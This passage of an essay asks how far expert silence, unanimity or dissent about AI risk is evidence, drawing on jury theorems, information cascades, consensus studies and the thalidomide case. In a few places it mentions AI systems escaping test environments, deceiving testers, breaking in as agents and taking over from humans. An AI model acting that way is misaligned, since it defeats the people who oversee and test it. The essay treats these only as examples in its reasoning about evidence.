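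SB 53 makes it safer for some people to speak, but it may not help an onlooker much. It protects reports to managers and the authorities, which an onlooker will hear about only if somebody publishes them. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem may have less protection. The danger must also be specific, and a general belief that the whole industry is going too fast hardly qualifies. The law would do little to help an AI company employee who shared the views of Ines Marten, the imaginary professor who wants inspections and a treaty.

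Resignations show that some employees of AI companies have had more doubts than the public knew about. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, announced in January 2025 that he had left, and said that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that the world was in peril from several connected crises, not only AI. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that September with a warning about extinction. Presumably each of them had been worried for some time before he resigned.

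It is much harder to say how many such employees remain. People who leave an AI company without any worries don't publish letters about it, so the departures that make the news are a biased sample. A worried employee may also stay because she thinks she can do more good from the inside, and she may be right. Her decision to stay would then look to outsiders like confidence in the company.

### Where doubting the danger is awkward

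In some circles, people feel pressure to voice their worries rather than hide them. Grace noticed that her account of embarrassment leaves out the obvious fact that a great many people love to be alarmed and are not shy about it. She suspects that once a worry belongs to a recognisable group, members win one another's approval by expressing it and hardly care if outsiders laugh. From then on, some people are embarrassed if they don't voice the worry, although others still find it embarrassing to do so.

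This seems to have happened with AI risk among effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, still considers himself one of them. He has complained that slowing AI down has become a "sacred" cause in the movement, and that a prominent member publicly called him a sellout and a traitor for starting an AI company. Barnett is describing a dispute he is part of, and founding a company to automate people's jobs is more provocative than doubting an argument. The replies to his complaint were also friendlier than it might suggest. One member thanked him for keeping such views in the discussion and said that the movement underrated how plausible they were. But someone with similar opinions who was more easily hurt by criticism might well have decided to write about something else.

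People can feel pressure to agree about methods as well as conclusions. One way to estimate the risk is to split it into a chain of steps, give each a probability and multiply them, which often produces a fairly low number. Soares has argued that this method is biased towards low answers. A writer in the same circles wanted to treat his argument as one consideration among several, but felt uneasy because people around him seemed to expect him to accept that it had settled the matter.

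A community like this can also lose track of how many informed people disagree with it. Soares once wrote that he thought almost no one who had studied the issues believed the danger was really small. Readers immediately objected. One reader pointed to Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who had closely read and replied to Yudkowsky's arguments and who, as the reader recalled, put the chance of doom at about 1 per cent. Another reader, who was more worried than that himself, said he had met educated sceptics who put it at 1 per cent or less.

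Some campaigners want to increase the pressure. One proposed online that the public should come to see AI development as shameful, arguing that most people are already worried and only need to learn that they are the majority. Another replied that this might backfire, because people look to AI scientists to tell them whether the danger is real, and campaigners can't easily shame those scientists while relying on them. Even if the plan worked, it would make the risk harder to judge, because researchers who had honestly concluded that AI was safe would start to keep quiet, and their silence would not be evidence of danger.

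All this weakens the mirror argument. The people who know the case for AI risk best, and so could best answer it, often have friends, colleagues or funders who believe it. A shortage of good replies from them is therefore less alarming than it would be if they had no such ties. Readers of the 2022 list of bloggers suspected the economist Tyler Cowen of this kind of tact. He had written that the topic was so complicated that it made his head hurt, and that he thought nuclear war was a much greater risk. One reader took the first remark as a polite way of saying that a rogue AI was too unlikely to bother with. The compiler found this believable because Cowen ran a grant programme that funded many effective altruists and might not want to alienate them. The following year Cowen publicly supported pressing ahead with AI.

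## Whether unanimity makes a view more credible

Silence and unanimity can look alike. A group is silent when nobody speaks, and unanimous when everyone has given the same answer to the question. Anna, the researcher who has never looked into AI risk, can be silent without having a view, but if asked, she should say that she doesn't know. A meeting at which nobody objects is only silent, unless the chair asks each person for their view.

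The 40 researchers at a laboratory might all favour AI acceleration and say it is not very risky, while the 40 regular writers on an online forum all fear it and say it is very risky. One group would be wrong even though both were unanimous.

### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the first theorem about the reliability of majorities in 1785. It concerns a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them right, and it has two conditions:

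- **Competence:** each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.
- **Independence:** one voter's mistake doesn't make anybody else's mistake more likely.

If both conditions hold, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) describe such results as the technical core of the argument that democracies can make good decisions.

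Suppose three people are each independently right 60 per cent of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 21.6 per cent, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2 per cent. So the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 11 people the figure is about 75 per cent, and with 101 it is about 98 per cent. If each person were right only 40 per cent of the time, adding people would make the majority less likely to be right.

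Under these conditions, unanimity has no special value because only the margin of the vote matters. Each supporter multiplies the odds in favour of an answer by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each opponent divides them by 1.5. If both answers are equally likely to begin with, a vote of 10 to 0 and a vote of 55 to 45 both give odds of about 58 to 1.

By the same calculation, the laboratory's vote would give odds of about 11 million to 1 that acceleration is not very risky, and the forum's vote would give the same odds that it is. At least one group must fail to meet the calculation's conditions, most likely independence. If 100 people copy one person who is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority of the 101 is also right 60 per cent of the time.

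Researchers' judgments may not be independent even when nobody copies anybody. Suppose that the evidence available to a whole field is misleading one time in ten. Each researcher has a 60 per cent chance of being right when the evidence is sound, and a 40 per cent chance when it is misleading. The majority view among three researchers is then right about 62 per cent of the time, and among 101 researchers about 88 per cent. But no group can do better than 90 per cent, because a very large group will almost certainly be wrong whenever the evidence is misleading.

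Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), who call the independence condition "notoriously violated", proved a similar result, that large crowds can err but still do better than small groups. In a handbook chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, they argue that independence and competence conflict. The example suggests how, since the researchers' mistakes are independent only once we hold fixed whether the evidence is misleading, and when it is misleading the researchers aren't competent.

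Both invented groups have this problem. The forum's writers have presumably read the same few books and essays, and the laboratory's staff work with the same models. If the essays or the models are misleading, all 40 people will tend to make the same mistakes.

### How a cascade starts

Copying others can be sensible for each person who does it. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how rational people who don't care about fitting in can still ignore what they know. Unlike pluralistic ignorance, this doesn't require anyone to hide a doubt.

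In a version of their model applied to AI, researchers announce one after another whether acceleration is safe or risky. The two answers are equally likely at the start. Each researcher has a private research result that points to the right answer 60 per cent of the time, and hears the earlier verdicts but not the results behind them.

1. The first researcher has only her own result, so she announces what it points to.
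2. The second can infer her result from her verdict. If his own result agrees, he announces the same. If it conflicts, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. Suppose the first two both said "safe". The third researcher should say "safe" even if her own result points to risk. The two verdicts outweigh her result, though only just, because the second may have come from a coin. She puts the probability of safety at about 53 per cent.
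4. The fourth knows that the third would have said "safe" whatever she had found, so he learns nothing from her verdict. He is in the position she was in, and he says "safe" too. So does everyone after him.

If the first two disagree, their results must have conflicted, and the third decides as if she were the first. Ohio State University's lecture notes on the paper compare this to deuce in tennis, where play goes on until somebody is two points ahead.

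The first two researchers both give the right verdict 48 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.8) and both give the wrong one 28 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.7). In the remaining 24 per cent, they disagree and the process starts again. So about 37 per cent of cascades settle on the wrong answer (0.28 / (0.48 + 0.28)). The chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is less than one in a thousand.

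In a cascade, where researchers follow earlier opinions instead of their own results, a thousand of them can agree almost completely and still have only a 63 per cent chance of being right. One researcher alone has a 60 per cent chance, and the majority of three who vote separately has a 65 per cent chance. Even when each private result is right 75 per cent of the time, about 19 per cent of cascades are wrong.

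Unanimity can be even weaker evidence when a respected leader speaks first. If the first speaker is slightly more accurate than everyone else, the second defers to her, and the whole field repeats one person's opinion. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that everyone from the third person on would be better off if the first were slightly less accurate than the rest, because the second would then use his own judgement. People at a meeting about AI risk might learn more if the junior members spoke first.

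One medical example is the removal of children's tonsils, which doctors did routinely for decades without controlled studies to support it. In England in 1938, the rate in some regions was half the national average and in others three times the average. The only cause anyone could find was a difference in medical opinion. A cascade in which doctors in each region followed the early adopters there would produce this pattern, but so would other kinds of imitation.

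In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén, a philosopher of science, argues that thinking for oneself is a suitable ideal for experts in particular. The cascade model suggests a reason, since the third researcher does slightly better for herself by copying but deprives everyone after her of the chance to learn from her result.

### Why a cascade is fragile

The thousandth verdict in a cascade adds nothing to the first two, so a little new evidence can undo all of them. Suppose a thousand researchers in a row have said "safe". Anyone who understands the process will put the probability of safety at only 63 per cent. If somebody then publishes a new result that points to risk and is no more reliable than each researcher's private results, the probability falls to 53 per cent.

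The next researcher whose own result points to risk will put the probability of safety at about 43 per cent and say "risky", while one whose result points to safety will still say "safe". Researchers are then using their own evidence again, and a new cascade may form in either direction. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast these cascades with conformity enforced by punishment, which grows stronger as more people join.

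Regular public information also makes a wrong cascade much less likely to last. If each private result is right 75 per cent of the time and nothing is published, the thousandth person has an 81 per cent chance of being in the right cascade. With an average of ten public results along the way, the chance is 98 per cent.

Cascades depend on people seeing one another's verdicts but not the reasons for them. If researchers published their results, a long enough run of contrary findings would change everybody's mind. Bikhchandani and colleagues also note that behaviour generally converges on the right answer when people can choose from a continuous range of actions. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 7 per cent reveals more than one who signs or refuses to sign a letter, so a field whose members publish estimates and arguments is less likely to settle on a wrong answer.

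This fragility offers a rough test for the laboratory and the forum. If a cascade produced the laboratory's unanimity, news like the attack on Hugging Face should have split the staff by turning some people's private doubts into disagreement. If all 40 still agree afterwards, they may have strong evidence of their own. Otherwise, their agreement has a more durable cause than a cascade, such as fear for their jobs or the way the laboratory hires. The same test would apply to the forum if several dangerous-looking models turned out to be easy to control.

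### Too good to be true

A unanimous verdict can also be less credible than one from fewer people. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated this for police identity parades, in which a witness tries to pick the culprit from a row of people. In earlier experiments, witnesses picked the culprit 52 per cent of the time when he was there. Gunn and colleagues estimated from these experiments that a witness would pick an innocent suspect about 13 per cent of the time in a fair parade of six.

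They then allowed for a small chance that the parade was biased, perhaps because the suspect was the only person who matched the description. In a biased parade, they assumed, every witness has a 90 per cent chance of picking the suspect whether he is guilty or not. If the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent beforehand, their formula gives these probabilities of guilt when all the witnesses pick him:

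| Witnesses, all agreeing | No parades biased | 1 in 10,000 biased | 1 in 100 biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88.0% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97.7% | 58.5% |

If one identity parade in a hundred is biased, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks when three witnesses agree and never reaches 95 per cent. Even if only one in 10,000 is biased, ten agreeing witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. This is because witnesses are forgetful, so ten of them should hardly ever all agree in a fair parade. Each agreement makes a biased parade about 1.7 times as likely relative to a fair parade with a guilty suspect. After ten agreements that factor has grown to about 240, which makes a biased parade the likelier of the two even if only one parade in a hundred is biased.

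Gunn and colleagues found a precedent in the Talmud. The Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges, and if all of them voted to condemn the defendant, he went free. The Talmud explains that the court had to put off sentencing until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. This reason seems closer to concern for the accused than to probability theory, but the rule fits the identity-parade figures, in which the probability of guilt is barely above a half when 23 witnesses agree.

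In this model, too much agreement lowers the probability of guilt back towards its starting value of 50 per cent but never below it, so it never becomes evidence of innocence. The result also depends on the assumption that a biased parade tells us nothing about guilt. If witnesses in a biased parade were still slightly more likely to pick a guilty man than an innocent one, confidence would fall and then rise again once there were enough witnesses.

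A similar fault could easily affect both the laboratory and the forum, because each may select its members by their opinions. If 40 independent researchers were each right 60 per cent of the time, they would all be right about once in 750 million tries. A laboratory that hires only people who favour speed is unanimous every time. So even someone who had put the chance of such hiring at one in a million should now think it a much more likely explanation for the unanimity. The same reasoning applies to a forum where people stop writing once they stop being afraid.

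Selection of this kind would make each group unanimous whether or not acceleration was dangerous, so neither group's unanimity would be evidence either way.

Unanimity is much less suspicious when the question is easy. Forty people who are each right 99 per cent of the time will all be right about two-thirds of the time. Every geographer thinks the Earth is round, and biased hiring isn't needed to explain that. But surveys have found AI researchers divided about the danger, so 40 identical answers to this question need explaining.

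### Leaving a view open to challenge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people need dissent to correct their opinions when they are wrong and to justify them when they are right. He thought that even a true belief is poorly supported if nobody has been free to attack it.

Suppose the laboratory publishes its own safety tests but doesn't let outsiders run theirs. Its staff may be right about the risk, but outsiders are poorly placed to prove them wrong, so by Mill's standard their confidence counts for little. Suppose the forum lets anyone post, but its readers vote unpopular posts out of sight. A sceptic who posts there once will probably not come back.

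Each group could easily test its opinions, since the 40 people in the other group would readily argue against them. If the forum's writers regularly answered the laboratory's best arguments in public and still all agreed, their agreement would be stronger evidence for their view than it is now. However, it might still partly reflect who joins the forum and who leaves.

### When shared knowledge is the best explanation

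Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that an outsider may trust a group's agreement if the best explanation for it is that the members know something. But the members may instead have been lucky, shared a bias, or agreed for reasons unrelated to the truth. In 1956, for example, leading geneticists signed an American report on atomic radiation that hid their serious disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they thought the public couldn't cope with uncertainty.

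Miller proposes three conditions, each of which a group can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

1. The members share standards of evidence and basic concepts, so that they are really agreeing about the same thing.
2. Several different kinds of evidence appear to support the view.
3. The members are socially diverse.

His example of failure on the first is a 1994 United Nations conference on population. One analyst thought its agreement held together partly because countries could read phrases such as "family planning" differently. The July 2026 letter from AI workers may have had the same weakness, if Soares was right that its "emerging risks" could mean almost anything. At the laboratory, two people might both answer "very risky" when one means human extinction and the other means a scandal that ruins the company. The forum may do better here, because its writers have probably spent more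 time arguing about definitions.

The laboratory's staff can cite a variety of evidence, such as test results, records of how customers use the models and studies of the models' inner workings. But all of this concerns existing systems, and the worry is mostly about future ones. The forum's writers might cite break-ins by AI agents, theoretical arguments and comparisons with evolution. If they all took these from one admired essayist, their agreement would be no stronger evidence than his opinion alone. Miller takes this point from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, whose example is a guru with blindly loyal followers.

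Miller defends the demand for diversity with an imaginary case. In it, scientists agree that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, and several kinds of study support them, but tobacco companies turn out to have paid for all the studies. The evidence is as varied as before, but the money now explains the agreement better than knowledge does. The laboratory is in much the same position, since one company pays all 40 of its researchers and may also have given them shares.

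The forum's writers have no common funder, so their lack of diversity is harder to see. They may have similar training and the same friends. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes deciding for oneself from having a different perspective, and argues that both make a mistaken consensus less likely. Forty writers could each work through the arguments carefully and alone, and still all miss something that an economist or a power-station engineer would have noticed.

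Diversity alone isn't enough, because different biases can point the same way. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors wrongly agreed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. Miller gives several unrelated reasons:

- An eminent scientist had published an influential paper that seemed to refute the rival theory, that bacteria were to blame.
- Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive in.
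- Drug companies sold antacids that patients had to keep taking, whereas antibiotics would cure an infection once.

In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with Helicobacter pylori and cured himself with antibiotics to make his case that the bacteria cause stomach ulcers. At an AI laboratory, engineers who love the work, managers who own shares and patriots who want to beat a rival country could form a coalition in favour of speed.

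### How a few dissenters can help the majority

Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that some dissent can make a majority view more credible. He calls it unanimity when virtually no expert disagrees with a theory, and consensus when a small but noticeable minority does. His main example is climate science, where about 97 per cent of the papers that took a position endorsed man-made warming. He thinks this is probably better evidence for a layperson than 100 per cent would have been.

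He imagines 100 experts, of whom a layperson already knows that at least 51 accept a theory. She thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of groupthink, in which virtually all the other 49 adopted the majority's opinion. Otherwise, each of the 49 judged separately, with a 90 per cent chance of being right. On these assumptions, the theory gets the most support when 95 of the 100 experts accept it. Acceptance by all 100 supports it about as much as acceptance by 86.

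If the theory is true and the 49 think for themselves, the chance that all of them accept it is about 0.6 per cent. The chance that exactly 44 do, for a total of 95, is about 18 per cent, or 32 times as high. Dellsén proves that 95 acceptances are better evidence than 100 unless groupthink also makes 95 at least 32 times as likely as 100. This assumes we can ignore the tiny chance that experts who think for themselves would agree so widely on a false theory. Groupthink would normally make 100 more likely than 95. Similarly, if an onlooker doesn't know whether the 30 possible critics from earlier decide separately, a single objection can reassure her more than complete silence, because it proves that they do.

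Dellsén makes an exception for questions that experts could hardly get wrong, such as whether bacteria cause tuberculosis. The effect of dissent on a view's credibility also depends on what the dissent reveals about the group. If a company employed one compliant critic to look open-minded, his dissent would add no credibility once people knew why he was there.

Suppose two of the laboratory's 40 researchers said openly that acceleration was very risky, and kept their jobs and friends. An onlooker could then be more confident that the other 38 were free to dissent. But she should still worry about hiring, because she wouldn't know how many other dissenters the laboratory had turned away. Two writers who dissented openly on the forum would be similar evidence about the forum, if the others kept replying to them.

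Dellsén argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* that when experts disagree about some questions, outsiders have more reason to trust them on the questions where they agree. If the forum's writers constantly disagree about when superintelligence will arrive and what governments should do, their agreement that it is dangerous is a little more credible. An onlooker might wonder what makes the pace of the laboratory's work different if its staff argue about everything else.

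She would learn most from claims that the laboratory and the forum agreed on. If all 80 people said that the newest models sometimes try to escape from their test environments, their agreement would be hard to explain by selection for opinion or by the laboratory's money, because the laboratory's staff would have good reason to wish the claim were false.

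## Critics who might never have existed

The laboratory's 40 researchers are unanimous, but there might have been two dissenters if the company had hired two different people. A whole field may also lack a critic because the person who would have made the case died young, went into patent law or was never born. It seems odd for the credibility of AI acceleration to depend on such accidents.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly raised this puzzle about disagreement in general in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). He observed that whether anyone disagrees about a question can depend on things that everyone would call irrelevant to the answer. For example, a tyrant might have killed all the would-be dissenters. Kelly concluded that the quality of the arguments for dissent is what matters, whether or not anyone is alive to make them.

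That is good advice for someone who can judge the arguments. But onlookers who count critics usually do so because they can't, so they need to know which missing critics to count.

### The tyrant and the coins

The philosophers Zach Barnett and Han Li try to answer Kelly's puzzle in *Conciliationism and Merely Possible Disagreement* (2016). Conciliationism is the view that people should become less confident, or even suspend judgement, when they find that somebody equally reliable disagrees with them. The puzzle is awkward for conciliationists because ignoring all possible critics would let the tyrant's survivors be as confident as they like, while counting them all would mean that nobody could be confident of anything, since somebody could have disagreed about almost everything.

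In their version of the story, the tyrant can foresee who would come to believe a certain claim, and he executes all 1,000 of them. The other 1,000 people deny the claim. Survivors who know what he did should be deeply worried. If all 2,000 people were equally reliable and judged independently, the 1,000 verdicts on each side would cancel out, and the survivors should be no more confident than before they asked anyone.

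Barnett and Li then compare people to coins. A warehouse holds a million coins, each with the same claim on one side and its denial on the other, and each weighted towards whichever is true. Nobody can flip the same coin twice. A good way to find out whether the claim is true is therefore to flip many coins and see which side comes up most often. If somebody destroys every coin that is about to land on the denial, the flipper should still count those coins as denials, because she knows how they would have landed.

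Now suppose a friend, Nina, searches the warehouse for coins that landed on the denial and returns with a list of 100. These coins did land that way, but the list is worthless as evidence because she could have found 100 whichever side was more common. The 100 coins nearest the door would be a far better sample, provided nobody had sorted them beforehand.

Barnett and Li turn this into a rule. A way of collecting opinions is good to the extent that the opinions it collects are divided in about the same proportions as those that people of that kind would form under normal conditions. The rule doesn't distinguish between real and possible people, so under it the survivors should count the opinions of the dead and the flipper should ignore Nina's list.

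One of their examples shows that even real disagreement can be worthless as evidence. A million students take a mathematics test, and each has a 90 per cent chance of getting any given question right. One student wants to check her answer to question 17, so she asks the teacher whether anybody disagreed with it, and the teacher names 100 students who did. If the student's answer is right, about 100,000 others disagreed with it, and if it is wrong, about 900,000 did. The teacher could easily find 100 names in either case, so the list shouldn't worry the student. But if she asks the student in the next seat and he disagrees, she should be much less confident.

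The rule works well for AI. Somebody might argue that a brilliant critic of acceleration could have been born in 1970 and wasn't. This argument is like Nina's list, because the person making it chose the opinion first and then imagined someone to hold it. They could as easily have imagined a brilliant champion of acceleration.

The laboratory's hiring could be more like the tyrant's case. Suppose it turned away 60 qualified applicants because they feared acceleration and hired the 40 who didn't. An onlooker who learns this should count all 100 opinions, which makes the vote 60 to 40 against acceleration.

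This only works if people judge at least partly for themselves. Barnett and Li argue that some copying does little harm. In their example, the first coin has a 75 per cent chance of landing on the truth. Each later coin has a 90 per cent chance if the coin before it was right and a 60 per cent chance if it was wrong. The majority of five such coins is right about 91 per cent of the time. But the example understates the harm of copying, because the later coins are also more accurate on average than the first. With five independent coins, each right 75 per cent of the time, the majority would be right only about 90 per cent of the time.

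They also say that cases in which possible disagreement matters are rare in real life. Mass executions of future dissenters are certainly rare, but OpenAI did a mild version of what the tyrant did when its secret agreements removed former staff's criticism from the public record and left their praise in place.

### Philosophers who took up other work

Nathan Ballantyne thinks that even critics nobody has suppressed should worry us. His paper *Counterfactual Philosophers* (2014) is about people who could have been working in philosophy but aren't, because they chose another profession or died too soon. Pigliucci (2012), in *Is there a problem of counterfactual philosophers?*, reports on a talk in which Ballantyne presented the idea. Fantl (2020), in *Knowing Our Limits*, reviews the book of that name in which Ballantyne later extended it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

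1. If a group of missing philosophers who shared my methods had examined my best arguments for a belief, they would very likely have given me a good reason to abandon it.
2. It is a historical accident that they never did.
3. I often have no good reason to dismiss the objections they would have raised.
4. So I should often be less confident of such beliefs than I am.

An obvious reply to premise 1 is that the missing philosophers might have had no good objection. Ballantyne answered in his handout that people who think so should be more imaginative. That answer needs more argument, but real cases support him. The philosopher Frank Ramsey died in 1930, aged 26. By then he had attacked John Maynard Keynes's theory of probability so effectively that Keynes largely conceded. If Ramsey had died at 20, Keynes might have believed his own theory for years longer.

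The argument is weaker when several people are likely to think of an objection, because losing one of them only delays it. In Ramsey's case, Bruno de Finetti was independently developing a similar theory of probability in Italy.

Another reply is that the missing philosophers would cancel out, with some attacking a belief and others defending it. Ballantyne asks what a person should do when two sources conflict about what she would find if she looked. For example, two trustworthy friends might have read a sealed report on AI, and one says it would terrify her while the other says it would reassure her. She shouldn't conclude that she can ignore the report. Fantl explains that possible answers to possible objections leave a person uncertain which would win.

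Ballantyne also argued that people who think their arguments are conclusive need a reason to think so. He added that shared methods don't guarantee shared conclusions, so people can't assume that philosophers who use their methods would agree with them. This seems right, since philosophers who share methods disagree constantly.

Suppose an onlooker is 90 per cent sure that acceleration is safe, but also thinks there is an even chance that a hundred more able critics would have found an objection good enough to bring her down to 50 per cent. These opinions are inconsistent. Even if she would become certain of safety when the critics found nothing, her two possible future estimates average 75 per cent, so she can't reasonably be more confident than that now. If she puts the chance of such an objection at one in ten, the limit is 95 per cent.

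Somebody who is 90 per cent sure of catastrophe faces the same limit, since people who never existed might have found a good reason for hope. The mere possibility of missing critics therefore counts against extreme confidence on either side, but it can't show which side is right.

The onlooker should also include only objections that would still move her after she had considered everything else she knew. Fantl gives the example of a trick proof that 2 equals 1. A person who can't find the mistake may still be sure there is one, because everything else she knows about numbers counts against the conclusion. Fantl would keep some of his own controversial beliefs on similar grounds, and he complains that Ballantyne seldom weighs the total evidence for particular beliefs. Neither side of the debate about superintelligence has evidence nearly as good as the evidence that 2 doesn't equal 1, so the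 onlooker should expect more objections to remain there than in the case of the trick proof.

Pigliucci asked Ballantyne, in effect, what difference the missing philosophers make, since nobody can hear them and people can only answer the critics who exist. Ballantyne seemed to want an argument for humility that stopped short of general scepticism. A reader of Pigliucci's blog made the sharper objection that imagining a person who finds a counterargument adds nothing to imagining the counterargument.

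The reader is mostly right about philosophers who were never born, since an onlooker can't check a list of arguments that nobody has thought of. But imagining critics can be useful when she can check records of who applied for a job, who got a grant and who signed a promise to keep quiet.

Pigliucci also thinks that accidents matter less where there is more data. A physicist can argue that experiments leave little room for a good theory without quarks, whereas philosophers have fewer facts to constrain their theories. In 2005, the debate about superintelligence was much more like philosophy than physics. By 2026, researchers could test real AI systems for deception and attempts to escape, so the loss of one clever writer should have mattered less.

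### When a missing advocate should change a mind

We can sometimes learn what a missing advocate thought. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing during the Second World War, opened a 1965 paper by claiming that the survival of man depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In 1998, he wrote in an autobiographical note that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would keep people from preventing a machine takeover. Hardly anybody knew about the note until the writer James Barrat described it in a 2013 book, so for fifteen years an onlooker would have counted Good as a supporter of building such machines quickly.

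An onlooker who learns of Good's change of mind should give it about as much weight as if he had announced it in 1998, because the reason she hadn't heard of it earlier had nothing to do with whether he was right. But he was only one person, and he hadn't worked on the AI systems that people worry about now.

More often, she knows that something removed critics from one side, as with the gag agreements at OpenAI, but not how many. She should then move back towards the estimate she had before she counted critics, but no further unless she has some idea of how many are missing, because there may have been only a few.

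Someone who knows only that other people could have existed should avoid extreme confidence but need not otherwise change her view. If she worries about critics of AI who were never born, but not about never-born critics of vaccination or never-born defenders of AI, she is choosing whom to imagine based on what she already believes.

### Thalidomide and Frances Kelsey

Thalidomide shows what can happen when one country has an obstinate critic and many others don't. In October 1957 the West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the drug as a sedative. Companies in dozens of other countries soon sold it too, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness.

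In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. A company could then start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey objected that the evidence of safety was incomplete, and she kept objecting as the company sent more evidence. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug for a long time. She then asked the company for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

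In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Its manufacturer, Grünenthal, stopped selling it within days. The company applying to sell it in the United States withdrew its application the following March.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Raised in Technophilia*, repeats a blog commenter's figures for the harm. Companies sold the drug in 50 countries under 40 names, and about 10,000 children were born with malformations, only 17 of them in the United States. The world total is an estimate that excludes miscarriages. In about ten of the American cases, the mothers had taken trial tablets from the company, and in the others the drug came from foreign sources. The commenter called the amount given away in America small, although it came to about 2.5 million tablets.

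Kelsey's career depended on some luck. In 1936, when her surname was still Oldham, a professor at the University of Chicago offered her a research post in a letter addressed to "Mr. Oldham". She later wondered whether he would have offered it if her first name had been Elizabeth instead of Frances. At Chicago she helped investigate a medicine that had killed more than 100 people. She also found that rabbit embryos couldn't break down quinine, although adult rabbits could, which gave her good reason to ask what a sedative might do to a fetus.

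But a different letter in 1936 would not necessarily have meant thousands of American victims, because another reviewer might also have found the application thin. American law let the FDA demand evidence of safety before a drug went on sale, so someone had to review the application. West Germany had no comparable system, so it lacked a reviewer's post more than it lacked a particular critic. An outsider can check whether such a post exists much more easily than whether a potential critic is missing.

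A West German who assumed in 1959 that she would have heard if thalidomide harmed babies was relying on coverage that didn't exist. Kelsey didn't know about the harm either. She objected that the company hadn't shown the drug to be safe. A survey in 1960 would probably have found no experts who believed that thalidomide caused birth defects, even in the United States, which kept it off the market.

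### The cost of delay

Slow drug approval also causes deaths. After giving the thalidomide figures, Yudkowsky asks how many Americans died waiting for drugs that patients in other countries could already buy. He cites an estimate that the FDA's slower process prevents 5,000 casualties a year by stopping harmful drugs and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good ones. On that estimate, the slower process causes at least 4 to 24 times as many casualties as it prevents, without counting drugs that nobody develops because approval is too expensive.

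The yearly totals may be ten times too high. They closely resemble ten-year figures that the policy analyst Dale Gieringer published in 1985. Such an error wouldn't affect the ratio, but the ratio depends on guesses about what would have happened to patients under a faster system.

If the ratio is roughly right, Kelsey's objection to thalidomide was much weaker evidence of danger than it seems in hindsight. An agency that delays most new drugs will delay the dangerous ones too. Before November 1961, someone who knew only that the FDA was holding a drug back would have been wrong to conclude that the drug was probably harmful.

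Some potential critics of delay are also missing. The parents of a child harmed by thalidomide knew which drug was responsible and could campaign against it, but the family of a man who died of a heart attack in 1970 didn't know that a drug on sale in Europe might have saved him. The people with the most reason to complain about caution are often the least able to, so counting complaints tends to make caution look better than it is.

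If faster AI progress would produce a cure for some cancer five years earlier, the patients whom a slowdown would kill can't identify themselves, but critics of acceleration ought to count them. However, the world discovered thalidomide's harm within about four years, partly by comparing people who had taken it with people who hadn't, and then stopped selling it, whereas nobody could learn from the mistake if AI caused human extinction.

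### A thinker with bad opponents

Yudkowsky is now among the best-known people who want to stop the development of superintelligence, but in the 1990s he wanted to build it as fast as possible. In *Raised in Technophilia* he blames his earlier view partly on the opponents of technology he had encountered.

Yudkowsky's father used to say that if the present system had existed a century earlier, the government would have banned cars to protect the saddle industry. When he was nine, Yudkowsky read *A Step Farther Out* by the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle, a reply to predictions of imminent famine and exhausted resources. He came to divide the world into scientists and engineers, who had raised living standards, and the sort of people who had once opposed smallpox vaccination and anaesthesia in childbirth. He also despised those who said solemnly that technology has risks as well as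 benefits. He assumed they wanted either applause or an excuse to regulate a technology out of existence.

In 1997 or 1998, Yudkowsky noticed that people on his own side were talking nonsense too. In an argument about molecular nanotechnology, the idea of building things atom by atom, some said that it would be easy to defend against attacks that used it. One proposed defence was an unbreakable wall of diamond, but Yudkowsky pointed out that diamond can't withstand a nuclear weapon. During this argument he realised for the first time that the survival of intelligent life was at stake.

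He decided that people should go "full steam ahead on AI" so that it would arrive before nanotechnology, though he might have been expected to become more cautious about AI. Wanting AI to come first gave him a new reason for his existing plan to build it quickly.

*A Prodigy of Refutation*, the next essay in the series, describes what happened when Yudkowsky announced the plan on a mailing list. Some people replied that a superintelligence would look after its own interests and seize all the resources. Others wanted a control system to watch it, or preferred humans simply because they were human. Yudkowsky thought their reasoning was poor and refuted their arguments. He later concluded that his skill at refuting others had made him too confident in his own view.

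His reasoning resembled the argument from missing critics. He had plenty of critics, but none he respected, and he treated the weakness of their arguments as support for his plan. People who object to new technology on principle would have made bad arguments against AI whether or not it was dangerous, so the likelihood ratio of those arguments was close to 1, and he should have learned almost nothing from them.

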